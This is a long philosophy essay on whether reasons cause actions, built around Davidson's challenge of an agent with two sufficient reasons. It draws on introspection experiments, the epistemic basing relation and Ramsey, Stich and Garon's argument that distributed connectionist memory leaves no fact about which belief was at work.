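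That conclusion does not follow. Doctors had to recognise influenza by its symptoms before anyone could look for a virus, but the virus is what makes an illness influenza. We can learn a fact before we learn what it depends on. Von Wright is more convincing when he points out that interpreters never use causes to decide between reasons. Kietzmann argues that the same holds of Davidson's interpreter, who fits a person's beliefs and wishes into a largely consistent whole without using causes. Davidson calls a reason the cause only after the interpreter has picked it as the most plausible one.

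D'Oro defends a view close to von Wright's. She imagines leaving her partner to do the school run while she attends a conference in Dublin. She loves the subject and has always wanted to see the city, and he wonders which of the two attractions took her there. She thinks he is asking which reason makes most sense of her going, given everything he knows about her, and that the answer is her real reason. If the two reasons seem equally good, he can ask whether she would have gone had the conference been in Reading.

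Sometimes even this leaves a tie, and D'Oro accepts that the interpreter then has no way to decide. She denies that causation should break the tie, just as two tennis players who have won the same number of games don't settle the set by playing football. But her comparison assumes that the question was only about making sense of the action, which Mele does not grant. Ordinary people don't seem to grant it either. Someone who wonders whether a friend helped her from kindness or for the money thinks there is something to know, even when both motives make excellent sense.

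Capraru adds that if the reason someone acts on is the one that makes most sense of her action, then people always act on the best of their reasons. But people put off work or drink too much for poor reasons, despite having better reasons not to. A follower of von Wright can partly answer this objection by saying that the best understanding of a weak-willed person includes his weakness. It is less clear how D'Oro could reply, since she holds that a reason explains an action by presenting it as the rational thing to do.

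### Going to the office as part of something larger

A cook who is asked why she is cracking eggs may say that she is making omelettes. She is explaining one action by a larger action that it is part of. Thompson and Eric Wiland hold that such explanations are the basic kind, and that "because I want omelettes" is a variant of them. Their view, called *naïve action theory*, follows Anscombe's discussion of a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water, and pumps the water to poison the people in a house.

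Fritts develops this into an account of how reasons explain. A *structural explanation* accounts for something by its place in a larger arrangement, regardless of how it got there. Two ice-cream sellers often end up side by side in the middle of a beach. The spread of customers along the sand explains this, because neither seller can gain by moving from that position, and we need not trace either seller's path. Fritts argues that an action has a place of this kind in the agent's practical reasoning, which starts with the larger activity, moves to the fact that some step would further it, and ends with taking that step.

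On this account, Alice has a *candidate* reason for going to the office if she believes that going would further some activity she is engaged in. She is running a project with her assistant and keeping up her correspondence, and she believes that going would further both, so she has two candidate reasons. Her actual reason is the activity that her trip is part of. The trip is part of running the project if she is in the course of running the project by making the trip. This can be true even if she never reaches the office, just as a woman can be building a house even if the result is too bad to be called one.

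Both arrangements are possible for Alice, and Fritts uses counterfactuals to explain what makes one of them the real one. In her own example, a woman buying eggs for omelettes would put them back if her partner called to say he wanted something else for dinner, and would mention the omelettes if anyone asked why she was buying eggs. Similarly, Alice's trip belongs to the project if she would turn back on hearing that the project meeting was cancelled, or would answer "I'm meeting my assistant" if a passenger on the bus asked about her trip.

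Backup reasons make it difficult to identify the reason someone acted on by asking what they would have done without it. Fritts considers a shopper who buys eggs because she is attracted to the seller, but who would have bought them anyway for omelettes if the seller had been away. She would therefore have gone to the stall even without the attraction. Fritts replies that we should consider the situation most like the actual one, in which the seller is missing and nothing else has changed. The shopper is not acting on her wish for omelettes in the actual situation, so she would not act on it in that one either, and she would stay at home.

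Capraru answers with a case that this reply does not cover. His supermarket discounts avocados every Thursday, and today he goes there to buy some. He is also running out of yogurt, which would have been reason enough to go, but the avocados come to mind first and he never thinks of the yogurt. If he heard that there was no discount, he would go through a checklist, as he always does when unsure whether to shop, and remember the yogurt. So in the situation most like the actual one where he hears there is no discount, he still goes, even though he actually went for the avocados.

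This seems decisive against the counterfactual about what the agent would have done. The counterfactual about what the agent would say is more plausible, since a shopper on his way to the avocados would say that he was going for avocados. But if Fritts relies on it, Adrian's case is a problem for her, because he would give the wrong answer with complete sincerity.

### Whether the counterfactuals are causes in disguise

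Sehon, Fritts and D'Oro all rely on counterfactuals about what the agent would have done, and Ginet may need to. A causalist can argue that these counterfactuals implicitly reintroduce causes. Fritts reports a version of this objection from Sarah Paul, who asked what makes such counterfactuals true. We expect Alice to turn back when the meeting is off, and not to start singing, because we have some idea of the processes that produce her behaviour. Paul concluded that these causal processes provide the explanation.

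Fritts replies that philosophers have accounts of counterfactuals that do not begin from causes. On Robert Stalnaker's account, "if the meeting were off, she would turn back" is true if she turns back in the possible situation most like the actual one in which the meeting is off. David Lewis had a similar account, but he went on to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. If Alice's trip depends on her wish in the way the counterfactual describes, then on Lewis's theory the wish caused the trip. Fritts might answer that Lewis required cause and effect to be distinct events, and that a trip is not distinct from the larger activity it is part of. Sehon can't give the same answer, since Alice's belief about where her assistant is and her walk to the library are plainly distinct.

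The answer depends largely on what we mean by a cause. If a cause is anything that would change the outcome if it were changed, then the counterfactuals in the goal-directed accounts describe causes. For example, changing Alice's belief about where her assistant is would change her route. Bradford Skow uses a definition of this kind to argue that almost any explanation of an event, including a structural one, is partly causal. Fritts answers that causalists about action have usually meant something stronger, a cause that *produces* the action, and that her account uses no such cause. She also thinks that someone who asks why Alice went wants to know what made going sensible, not what brought it about.

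The goal-directed accounts therefore seem committed to the modest causal claim that what Alice believes and wants makes a difference to what she does, but they are not committed to essential causalism. Wilson could consistently accept this, since he thought that basic causalism might be right. Sehon also allows that everything Alice does has a causal history, but he thinks that the causal histories of different purposeful actions have nothing in common that physical science could describe.

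### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Capraru thinks that non-causalists have answered Davidson, and that causalism needs a better argument. His argument is that people are more likely to do something when they have a reason to do it. If Alice had no reason to go to the office, she would probably stay at home, and if she acquired a good enough reason to go to the dentist, she would probably go there. We should expect this pattern if reasons cause actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they do not.

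Wilson addressed half of this by treating it as a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective in view does not even try to act. Capraru replies that this leaves out the other half, which is that people would often have done something else if they had had good reasons to. He also doubts that being rational is the kind of fact that has no explanation. In his example, a man who has slept badly eats a whole meringue pie he was saving for his guests. The next day he eats sensibly, and the good night's sleep in between explains why he is rational again.

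Capraru challenges non-causalists to explain why actions agree with reasons, and they could respond in several ways. They could say that the two just happen to agree, which is possible but very unlikely. They could say that a common cause, perhaps one that cognitive science has yet to discover, produces first the reason and then the action. Capraru grants that finding such a cause would meet his challenge. Or they could say that an agent's intentions or purposes cause her actions, and that she forms these "in the light of" her reasons. Capraru objects that if her reasons cause her to form the intention, then they also cause the action, and if they don't, the agreement between her intentions and her reasons is just as puzzling.

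This is a good argument for basic causalism, though Capraru claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. But it concerns reasons in general, and Alice's case is harder because both her reasons make it likely that she will go. Reasons and actions would agree just as closely if all her desires and beliefs jointly caused her to go to the office, and the trip could not be attributed to any one reason.

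Capraru has a further argument for essential causalism. Suppose the reason a person acts on always causes the action, but something else, such as Ginet's accompanying intention, makes it her reason. Then the causal connection always accompanies the intention, and that needs an explanation. It is simpler to suppose that the causal connection itself makes it her reason. The argument works only if the reason a person acts on is always a cause by itself, and the agreement between reasons and actions does not establish that.

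Causation alone may not be enough to pick out a person's reasons. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, describes someone who walks to the library to borrow a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice. Both desires helped to cause the same walk, but avoiding the ice was not a reason for going to the library. Asarnow concludes that a reason must also make sense of the action under the description we are explaining. This requirement excludes the ice as a reason for going to the library, but it doesn't help with Alice, because both her reasons make sense of her going to the office.

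### If all Alice's beliefs share the same weights

Suppose Alice's memory is a network with distributed storage. Sehon's account could still be true of her. It requires that her behaviour follow her goal as circumstances change, and a network can behave that way whether or not it stores its items separately. Alice's behaviour shows this pattern if news about the assistant sends her to the library and news about the e-mail server doesn't turn her back. If her behaviour would follow the same pattern with either goal, though, Sehon has to appeal to an irreducible fact about her aim. It is hard to see what such a fact would add to a network in which every step is multiplication and addition.

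Ginet's account has a stronger requirement. Alice must be able to intend to see her assistant by this trip without intending to send e-mail by it, so her intentions have to be distinct even if her beliefs are not. A network may be able to meet this requirement fairly easily, because an intention that accompanies an action exists while she acts, and so would more naturally correspond to activations than to weights. The stored beliefs could all be mixed together in the weights, provided that the activations differed according to what she intended.

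On Anscombe's account, Alice must know why she is going and be able to say so. Her answer would be another output of the same network, and it need not come from a separate record of the belief that moved her, because Anscombe did not regard such answers as reports on inner causes. Fritts's account requires Alice to be engaged in an activity and to have certain dispositions to speak and act, none of which depends on a separate state for each belief. Von Wright's and D'Oro's accounts require the least, because if the reason Alice acted on is the one that fits best with the rest of her life, we can identify it without knowing how her memory works, just as we do now.

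Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that a distributed memory would show that there are no beliefs, because common sense takes beliefs to be separate causes. If one of the non-causal accounts is right about what we mean by acting for a reason, common sense never took beliefs to be separate causes, and a distributed memory doesn't threaten them. Capraru's argument doesn't bring the threat back, because it requires only that what Alice believes and wants should affect what she does, and in a distributed network it does, through every weight at once. That isn't enough for a causalist who thinks that one of her two reasons caused the trip while the other played no part, or for anyone who agrees with Mele that there is a truth about which reason she acted on even when both fit everything she would say or do.

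## Does a person always act on a definite one of two reasons?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's case against networks relies on the principle of individual efficacy, which holds that it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role in a given episode, and that the question typically has a definite answer. Davidson and most of the philosophers who offered non-causal accounts started from a similar picture of people. But if people with two good reasons for an action never act on exactly one of them, Davidson has nothing to explain, and a network isn't a worse model of a person because it can't do so either.

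### Two reasons for the same action

People often explain why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call such an explanation *contrastive*, and they call the thing that didn't happen the *foil*. The right answer depends on the foil. Suppose Alice took the nine o'clock bus. If a neighbour asks why she took the bus rather than her car, the answer may be that the car has a flat tyre. If he asks why she took the nine o'clock bus rather than the ten o'clock one, the flat tyre doesn't explain her choice.

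Dickenson's *Reasons, Causes, and Contrasts* (2007) argues that Davidson's challenge calls for a contrastive explanation of why Alice acted on one reason and not the other. The causalist's answer doesn't explain why the first reason did the causing, and Dickenson thinks the best explanation would add that it had more *motivational strength*. But a non-causalist can also say that one reason was stronger, so the challenge no longer favours the causalist. Dickenson's dissertation, *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), concludes that whichever side has the better account of strength will have the more plausible theory of action. Dickenson finds the standard accounts unsatisfactory, including the causal ones, and prefers an interpretationist account, which ties a reason's strength to how we make sense of the agent.

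Strength helps to explain how people choose between actions that exclude each other. If Alice wants to see her assistant and also wants to stay in bed, the stronger wish will usually win. But her wishes to see him and to send e-mail don't compete, because one trip satisfies both. Both may move her to go, just as two people pushing a stalled car both help to move it, even if one is much stronger. Alice may also act on the weaker reason if it is the only one she thinks of that morning. So the reason she acted on can't simply be the stronger one. The same difficulty affects a non-causal view that Queloz discusses under the name *deliberationism*, on which the reason someone acted on is the one that weighed most in her deliberation. When both reasons favour the same action, she has no need to weigh them against each other.

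George Botterill doubts that there is anything for Davidson's argument to explain. In *Right and Wrong Reasons in Folk-Psychological Explanation*, he grants that everyday thinking seems to allow that someone can have two reasons and act on only one. But he argues that this possibility becomes problematic once we see explanations by reasons as contrastive.

Alice's case shows how the doubt arises. If we ask why she went to the office rather than staying at home, her wish to see her assistant and her wish to send e-mail both favour going, and it is hard to see what would keep either out of the explanation. If we ask why she went to the office rather than the library, where she could also have sent e-mail, only her wish to see her assistant explains the choice. If we ask why she didn't meet him at a café with no internet connection, only her wish to send e-mail does. Each wish is the only answer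 to one of these questions, but that doesn't imply that she went for that reason alone.

People nevertheless say things like "I did it because of this, and not because of that". Queloz quotes an example from Wittgenstein: "I'm leaving the room, but not because you tell me to". Botterill accepts that such statements can be sincere and regards them as reports of the speaker's conscious practical reasoning, but he argues that they have no authority about the mechanism that moved the speaker.

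The best reply to Botterill is that something can favour an outcome over its foil without explaining it. Suzy's throw and Billy's throw each favoured a shattered bottle over an intact one, but only Suzy's explains why the bottle shattered, because Billy's rock never hit it. So the contrastive reading makes exclusive action doubtful only if every reason a person has that favours her action also contributes to it. Capraru's shopper, who went for avocados and never thought of the yogurt, is a counterexample. His need for yogurt favoured the trip over staying at home but, on the face of it, contributed nothing to it.

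This reply works best when one of the reasons never comes to mind. Botterill's doubt is harder to dismiss when the agent has considered both. For example, a manager might fire a cashier for stealing and say that his years of disliking her had nothing to do with it. But he let a friend off with a warning for stealing, so his dislike seems to be part of why he fired her rather than warning her. Even if he set his dislike aside and considered only the theft, it may have made the theft seem more serious.

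There may sometimes be no fact about which reason a person acted on. Queloz accepts this consequence of the view that the reason someone acted on is the one that best fits the pattern of her behaviour. Someone shifty and changeable enough, like the title character of Diderot's *Rameau's Nephew*, would have no pattern for a reason to fit. Queloz points out that Davidson's view has the same consequence, since his interpreter also needs people to be largely consistent. Alice's difficulty is different, because her life is perfectly coherent and both of her reasons fit it.

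### Evidence about one person

Alice may have considered neither, one or both of her reasons this morning. Four kinds of evidence bear on what moved her: what she does when we take one reason away, what she attends to, how she carries out the action, and what she says. The table shows what we would expect in three cases. In the first, the e-mail did not move her, but it would have been enough to make her go without the other reason.

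| What moved Alice | If the assistant is away | What she thinks about as she leaves | How she makes the trip | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant | She still goes, for the e-mail | The assistant | She brings notes for him and goes straight to his room | "To see him" |
| Both, and either was enough | She still goes | Both | She prepares for both | She mentions both |
| Both, and neither was enough | She stays at home | Both | She prepares for both | She mentions both |

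Taking a reason away identifies the third case, but it doesn't separate the first from the second. What Alice attends to and how she makes the trip can separate those two, so the four kinds of evidence together might distinguish all three. None of this evidence is conclusive. Alice could think about her e-mail all the way to the bus stop without it influencing her, or it could influence her without her thinking about it. She might prepare for her e-mail only because she is going in anyway. If we observe her over many Mondays when the assistant is away, we learn what her e-mail is usually enough to make her do, but not what it did this Monday.

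Queloz describes how Wittgenstein used this kind of evidence in an imagined case. Wittgenstein is walking by a river with a student, James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may have subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein would accept the first explanation if Taylor had never shown any unfriendly feelings, was known to be truthful, and had a church steeple in front of him to point at. This works because the facts fit one explanation much better than the other. If Taylor had disliked Wittgenstein and there had also been a steeple, this kind of evidence would have left the question open.

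As Hutto argues, saying that reasons are causes doesn't explain how we determine which reason someone acted on. Whatever our theory, we usually give the most weight to the agent's own account, and psychologists have tested how reliable such accounts are.

### What people say influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their experiments, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers in a later word-association task. For example, the psychologists expected students who had memorised "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such pairs made the target answer more frequent, on average doubling its frequency from 10% to 20%.

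The psychologists then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the psychologists asked directly whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said the pairs probably had. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students were aware of the influence. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number they estimated the pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words no students reported an influence, and for others far more reported one than the estimated number influenced.

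That estimate has a weakness that matters a good deal for Alice. Suppose that 20 of 100 students who memorised a pair give the target answer, and only 10 of 100 who never saw the pair do. By Nisbett and Wilson's method, the pair influenced 10 students, but no one can tell which 10 of the 20. Some of the other 10, who would have said "Tide" anyway, may also have said it this time because of "ocean–moon", just as Suzy's rock broke a bottle that Billy's would have broken. If such a student says the pair influenced him, he is right, but the estimate leaves him out. Comparing groups therefore shows how many more people gave an answer because of the pair, which may be fewer than the number the pair prompted.

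Nisbett and Wilson also retell an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Some of them had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had found to be useless. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

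Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked about such influences judge how plausible a cause sounds, using widely shared ideas. A weight on a string, for example, sounds like a good reason for thinking of a pendulum. As evidence, they note that people who only read descriptions of the experiments made much the same mistakes as those who took part. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may be applying the general idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, after checking that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Reports can therefore be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. Both of Alice's reasons are noticeable and plausible, so she is probably right that each is the kind of thing that would send her to the office. But because they are equally plausible, plausibility doesn't help her tell which one did.

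Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be about as inaccurate as the participants' reports. The cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient for the responses, in which case participants could have been right that something else mattered more. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. And asking people a few seconds or minutes afterwards doesn't show what they could have reported if someone had interrupted them during the process and trained them to pay attention to it.

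Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report on, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of these studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers investigate when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

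In the best-known of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, fifty-two passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds to concluding from this that introspection is untrustworthy. It argues that this conclusion confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and confuses introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back afterwards.

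This seems right about the stockings. A woman who says she chose the right-hand pair for its knit is wrong if she thinks its knit was better. But she may be correct that she chose it because its knit seemed better, even though the pair's position made it seem better. The position wasn't one of her reasons, since nobody wants stockings because they are on the right.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is harder to explain this way. Students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was friendly in one version and rigid and intolerant in the other, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same. Most students who saw the friendly version found these features attractive, while most who saw the other version found them irritating. The second group insisted that disliking the features had lowered their opinion of him. The experiment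 suggests that the reason they gave was backwards, and that their dislike of him made the features irritating. The accent could still have added a little to their dislike once they found it irritating.

These results make it harder to hold, as the Anscombe-style accounts do, that Alice's sincere answer normally settles why she went. They don't show that there is no truth about her reason. An experimenter who shows that someone is wrong about what influenced him has to find out what did, and in Maier's experiment one hint influenced people while the other didn't. But Maier's subjects had hints, not two reasons for the same action, and none of these experiments took a person with two sufficient reasons and showed that one of them had no effect. So Botterill's question remains open for the cases that matter most to Davidson, and the sincere statements that make the answer seem obvious are weak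 evidence.

### Believing on one ground while having another

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have the same problem with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the *basing relation* as the relation between a belief and a reason for which a person holds it. Most epistemologists think that good reasons justify a belief only if the person bases the belief on them. Suppose a juror has heard strong evidence that the defendant is innocent, but she believes it only because of her horoscope. On this view, the evidence doesn't justify her belief, because she doesn't base her belief on it.

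Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring* gives an example much like Alice's. So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs with that appearance are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede points to it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun believes it is one, and she has two independent reasons: what she remembers and what Adede said.

The rival accounts of basing resemble the rival accounts of acting for a reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes the causal account and three alternatives. On the *doxastic* account, whether a person bases her belief on a reason depends on whether it seems to her a good reason for the belief. On the *dispositional* account, it depends on whether she would tend to revise or give up the belief if she lost the reason, and on a fourth account, it depends on what she would say in the belief's defence. The doxastic and dispositional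 accounts give different results in So-Hyun's case. Both reasons probably seem good to her, so on the doxastic account she bases her belief on both. But if she lost either one she would keep her belief because of the other, so on a simple dispositional account she bases it on neither. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* reports that no analysis is generally accepted.

In 1979 Marshall Swain proposed a causal account on which a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason caused the belief, or would have caused it had the actual cause been absent. If the juror would have relied on the evidence without her horoscope, she bases her belief on the evidence too, even though it had no effect on her. This account has some appeal if we want to know how secure her belief is, since the evidence would have led her to it even if she had never read the horoscope.

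Applied to actions, Swain's proposal would remove the distinction that Davidson started from. Alice would have gone to the office for her e-mail if she had not wanted to see her assistant, so the e-mail would count as a reason she acted on, even if it played no part in her going this morning. The same would be true of any other reason that would have been enough to make her go without the actual one.

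Critics also found it hard to say how many backup reasons the proposal should count. Suppose So-Hyun believes Adede, would have relied on her memory if Adede had said nothing, and would have read the tag on the dog's collar if her memory had also failed. Swain's proposal counts the memory but not the tag, since the tag would have caused her belief only if both Adede's word and her memory had been absent. The critics argued that there is as much support for counting the second backup as the first. But if we count the second, we should also count a third and a fourth, and So-Hyun would end up basing her belief on almost every sufficient reason she has.

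Most epistemologists therefore require that a reason cause or sustain the belief. They argue that if we learn an eyewitness's testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, a juror believes the defendant is guilty, we conclude that the testimony wasn't her reason. As with Alice's trip, making a difference can't simply mean that she would have given up the belief without the testimony. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes McCain's causal theory, which explains basing through interventions. McCain holds that this avoids the problems of overdetermination and deviant causal chains. To apply the theory to So-Hyun, we would have to be able to change what she remembers about the breed without changing what she heard Adede say.

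## Why might a distributed network contain no such fact?

If So-Hyun's two reasons are stored in different places in her memory, we can easily imagine changing one without the other. Ramsey and colleagues built two small networks in which, they argued, no item is stored in a place of its own. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them.

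### What Henry forgot

Ramsey and colleagues argue that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He has forgotten nothing else. The story may be unlikely, but we easily understand it. They allow that Henry's belief depends on others, since someone who knew nothing about cars or keys could not have it. They claim only that someone with the necessary background beliefs can gain or lose this one belief while keeping the rest.

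Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, qualifies the claim that beliefs come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him, so beliefs seem to come and go in small clusters. She otherwise accepts the claim, and her qualification doesn't affect Alice's case, because Alice's beliefs about her assistant and about her e-mail can belong to different clusters.

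Common sense also explains what beliefs do by what they are about. People who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who then come to believe that there is snow there, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. This generalisation covers all such people, however much they otherwise differ. Ramsey and colleagues infer that common sense treats the people who share a belief as a *natural kind*, a class whose members are alike in a way that can figure in scientific laws.

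These claims, together with the claim that beliefs cause behaviour, make up propositional modularity. It implies that Alice's two beliefs can play separate roles in her psychology, and that anyone who shares one of her beliefs has something psychological in common with her.

### A memory with a place for each item

Ramsey and colleagues point out that almost all the models of memory that psychologists proposed before connectionism fit this picture. Some represent beliefs as sentences that the system copies from a large long-term store into a small working memory when needed. Others are *semantic networks*, like those of Collins and Quillian (1972). A semantic network is like a diagram in which each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. It has little in common with the networks of units and weights described so far. A question activates part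 of the diagram, and the activation spreads along the links until the search ends. Psychologists use assumptions about how it spreads to predict how quickly and accurately people will answer.

Removing the node for one proposition leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. There is also a definite fact about which propositions a search activated. For example, if a search ends without reaching the node for "cats have paws", that proposition played no part in the answer.

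If Alice's memory were a semantic network, her belief that the assistant is at the office and her belief that she can send e-mail there would each have their own node. If the search on Monday reached only the node for the assistant before she decided to go, her belief about e-mail played no part. If it reached both nodes, we would still not know whether both beliefs contributed, because a node can be active without affecting the decision. But the activation of each node would be a separate event, so an experimenter could hold one fixed while changing the other.

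Even traditional models cannot give every belief its own entry, because people have too many beliefs. Egan notes that defenders of these models have therefore reserved explicit entries for a core of beliefs and treated the rest as dispositions. She objects that they have not explained how a belief outside the core could come to play a role in a mental process. So if Alice's belief about her assistant is not in the core, we may not be able to tell from a traditional model whether she acted on it either.

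### Networks A and B

The argument of Ramsey and colleagues covers only neural networks that meet two conditions. First, information must be so widely distributed that we cannot isolate the representation of any particular proposition, and no hidden unit stands for anything in particular, such as "fur". Second, the modellers must intend the network as a theory of memory itself, not of how the brain implements a more traditional memory. If a network merely implemented a semantic network, beliefs would still exist, just as a document exists in a computer although no single transistor corresponds to it.

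Network A, their example, has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It classifies sixteen short sentences about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. An output close to 1 means "true", and one close to 0 means "false". Eight input units encode the animal and the other eight encode the feature. The table shows some of the codes, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off.

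| Sentence | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Output wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | Not in the training set |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | True (Network B only) |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by *back propagation*, a procedure that works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust each weight, including those leading to hidden units. They stopped when every true sentence gave an output above 0.9 and every false one gave an output below 0.1. A network of this size has 68 weights and 5 biases, and these 73 numbers store everything it has learned.

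When the network receives "Dogs have fur", eight input units are on. Each hidden unit adds up the weights from those eight units and its own bias, and the output unit combines the results from the four hidden units. The network uses the same four hidden units for all the other sentences, and different sentences also share input units. For example, the first two input units are on for every animal, so the weights from them contribute to every answer.

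According to Ramsey and colleagues, storage in Network A is distributed, so "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular sentence played a causal role in an answer. Anyone can write down all 73 numbers and follow the arithmetic, but on their view nothing in it corresponds to one sentence helping to produce the answer while another does not.

Ramsey and colleagues also compared Network A with Network B, which they trained in the same way but with a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". If we added this sentence to a semantic network, we could point to the new node. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues say these differences do not correspond in any systematic way to the added sentence.

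Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks to argue that people who share a belief need not form a natural kind. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of others trained on a few more or fewer sentences. They argue that, apart from giving the right answer, these networks have nothing in common that the theory of such networks could describe.

This argument is weaker. Ramsey later wrote that he was more inclined to agree with his critics on this issue and would revise what the 1990 paper had said. Laakso and Cottrell (2000) found that networks with different structures trained on the same task develop very similar activation patterns. Networks can therefore have similar activations even when we see no resemblance in their weights.

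The argument about natural kinds also matters less for Alice, because Davidson's theory already allows her remembering her assistant to be a different kind of brain event every Monday. Even if two people who share a belief have nothing in common inside, each may still act on one definite reason. The threat to Davidson's account is the claim that nothing inside a single person distinguishes the belief that was active from the one that was idle.

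### One sentence at a time

Network A does not have reasons in the sense that Alice does, because it has no desires and performs no actions. It receives one sentence and classifies it as true or false. Its task does not require two beliefs to favour the same action or lead to the same conclusion, so Ramsey and colleagues illustrate that possibility with people, such as Alice and a detective who could reach one conclusion by two routes.

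Network A also keeps no trace of one sentence when it receives the next, whereas Alice can think of her assistant at breakfast and still have him in mind at the bus stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the two main lines of reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so they cannot show that a network adequate for human thinking would lack beliefs.

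Critics of Ramsey and colleagues' models objected, for example, that the networks would not scale up to thousands of sentences, or that people can learn a fact by hearing it once, whereas a network needs extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that they are defending a conditional, which would still be true if these objections showed that human memory is not such a network. This is correct, but it also means that their argument threatens Alice's beliefs only to the extent that her memory resembles Network A.

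The network comes closest to having two grounds for one conclusion in its response to "Cats have legs", a sentence outside its training set. It had been trained on the propositions that dogs have legs and that cats have fur, paws and fleas. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales", which was also new to it, as false. Ramsey and colleagues mention these results to show that their networks can generalise.

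If a person gave the first answer, we could ask what she based it on. She might have reasoned that cats resemble dogs, which have legs, or that an animal with paws must have legs. In a semantic network, we could see which nodes the search had activated. Network A computes every answer with the same weights and the same arithmetic, and no step corresponds to using "Dogs have legs" rather than "Cats have paws".

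The question might also have no answer because of how the sentences are coded. The last six feature units form three pairs, and in Network A's sentences the two units in each pair are always on or off together. Fur, paws, fleas and legs each switch on two or three pairs, whereas scales, fins and gills each switch on only one. All sixteen training sentences therefore fit a single rule. A sentence about a dog or a cat is true if at least two pairs are on, and a sentence about a fish is true if only one is.

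This rule also gives the right answers for the two new sentences. If training led the network to something like this rule, its 73 numbers may hold one regularity from which all the answers follow, rather than sixteen separate beliefs mixed together. It would then be a mistake to ask which of the sixteen beliefs was at work, but not because the network had distributed them. The question would be equally mistaken for someone who had learned only the rule, even if her memory stored it in a single place.

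### Causes that are not separate parts

Egan reconstructs the argument in four steps.

1. The network has no functionally discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. Therefore the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular episodes.
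4. Therefore, if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Egan accepts the first step for a wide range of networks, but objects that the second does not follow from it unless a representation must be a separate part to be a cause. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that it must. They would have to show that distributed representations are epiphenomenal, and she points out that researchers who work on such representations do not treat them that way.

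This objection succeeds against the second step as she states it. A crowd's weight can bring down a footbridge even though its weight is not a separate part of the crowd. Similarly, the information that the assistant is at the office could help cause Alice to go there even if it were spread over every connection weight in her memory.

Distributed representations can be causes, but Ramsey and colleagues also need to distinguish one belief from another. Suppose everyone on the bridge came to see both the boat race and the fireworks. It makes little sense to ask whether the boat-race crowd or the fireworks crowd brought the bridge down, because they are the same people. Similarly, if the same weights hold both of Alice's beliefs in the same way, both beliefs may be causes of her trip, but we cannot say that she went because of one and not the other.

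Egan's second objection applies even if the second step is true. She argues that something can be a separate cause in a theory at one level without being one in the theory at the level below. Molecular geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. In the same way, beliefs could be separate causes in folk psychology but not in the theory of networks. On her view, folk psychology describes only what beliefs do, not how anything inside us realises them.

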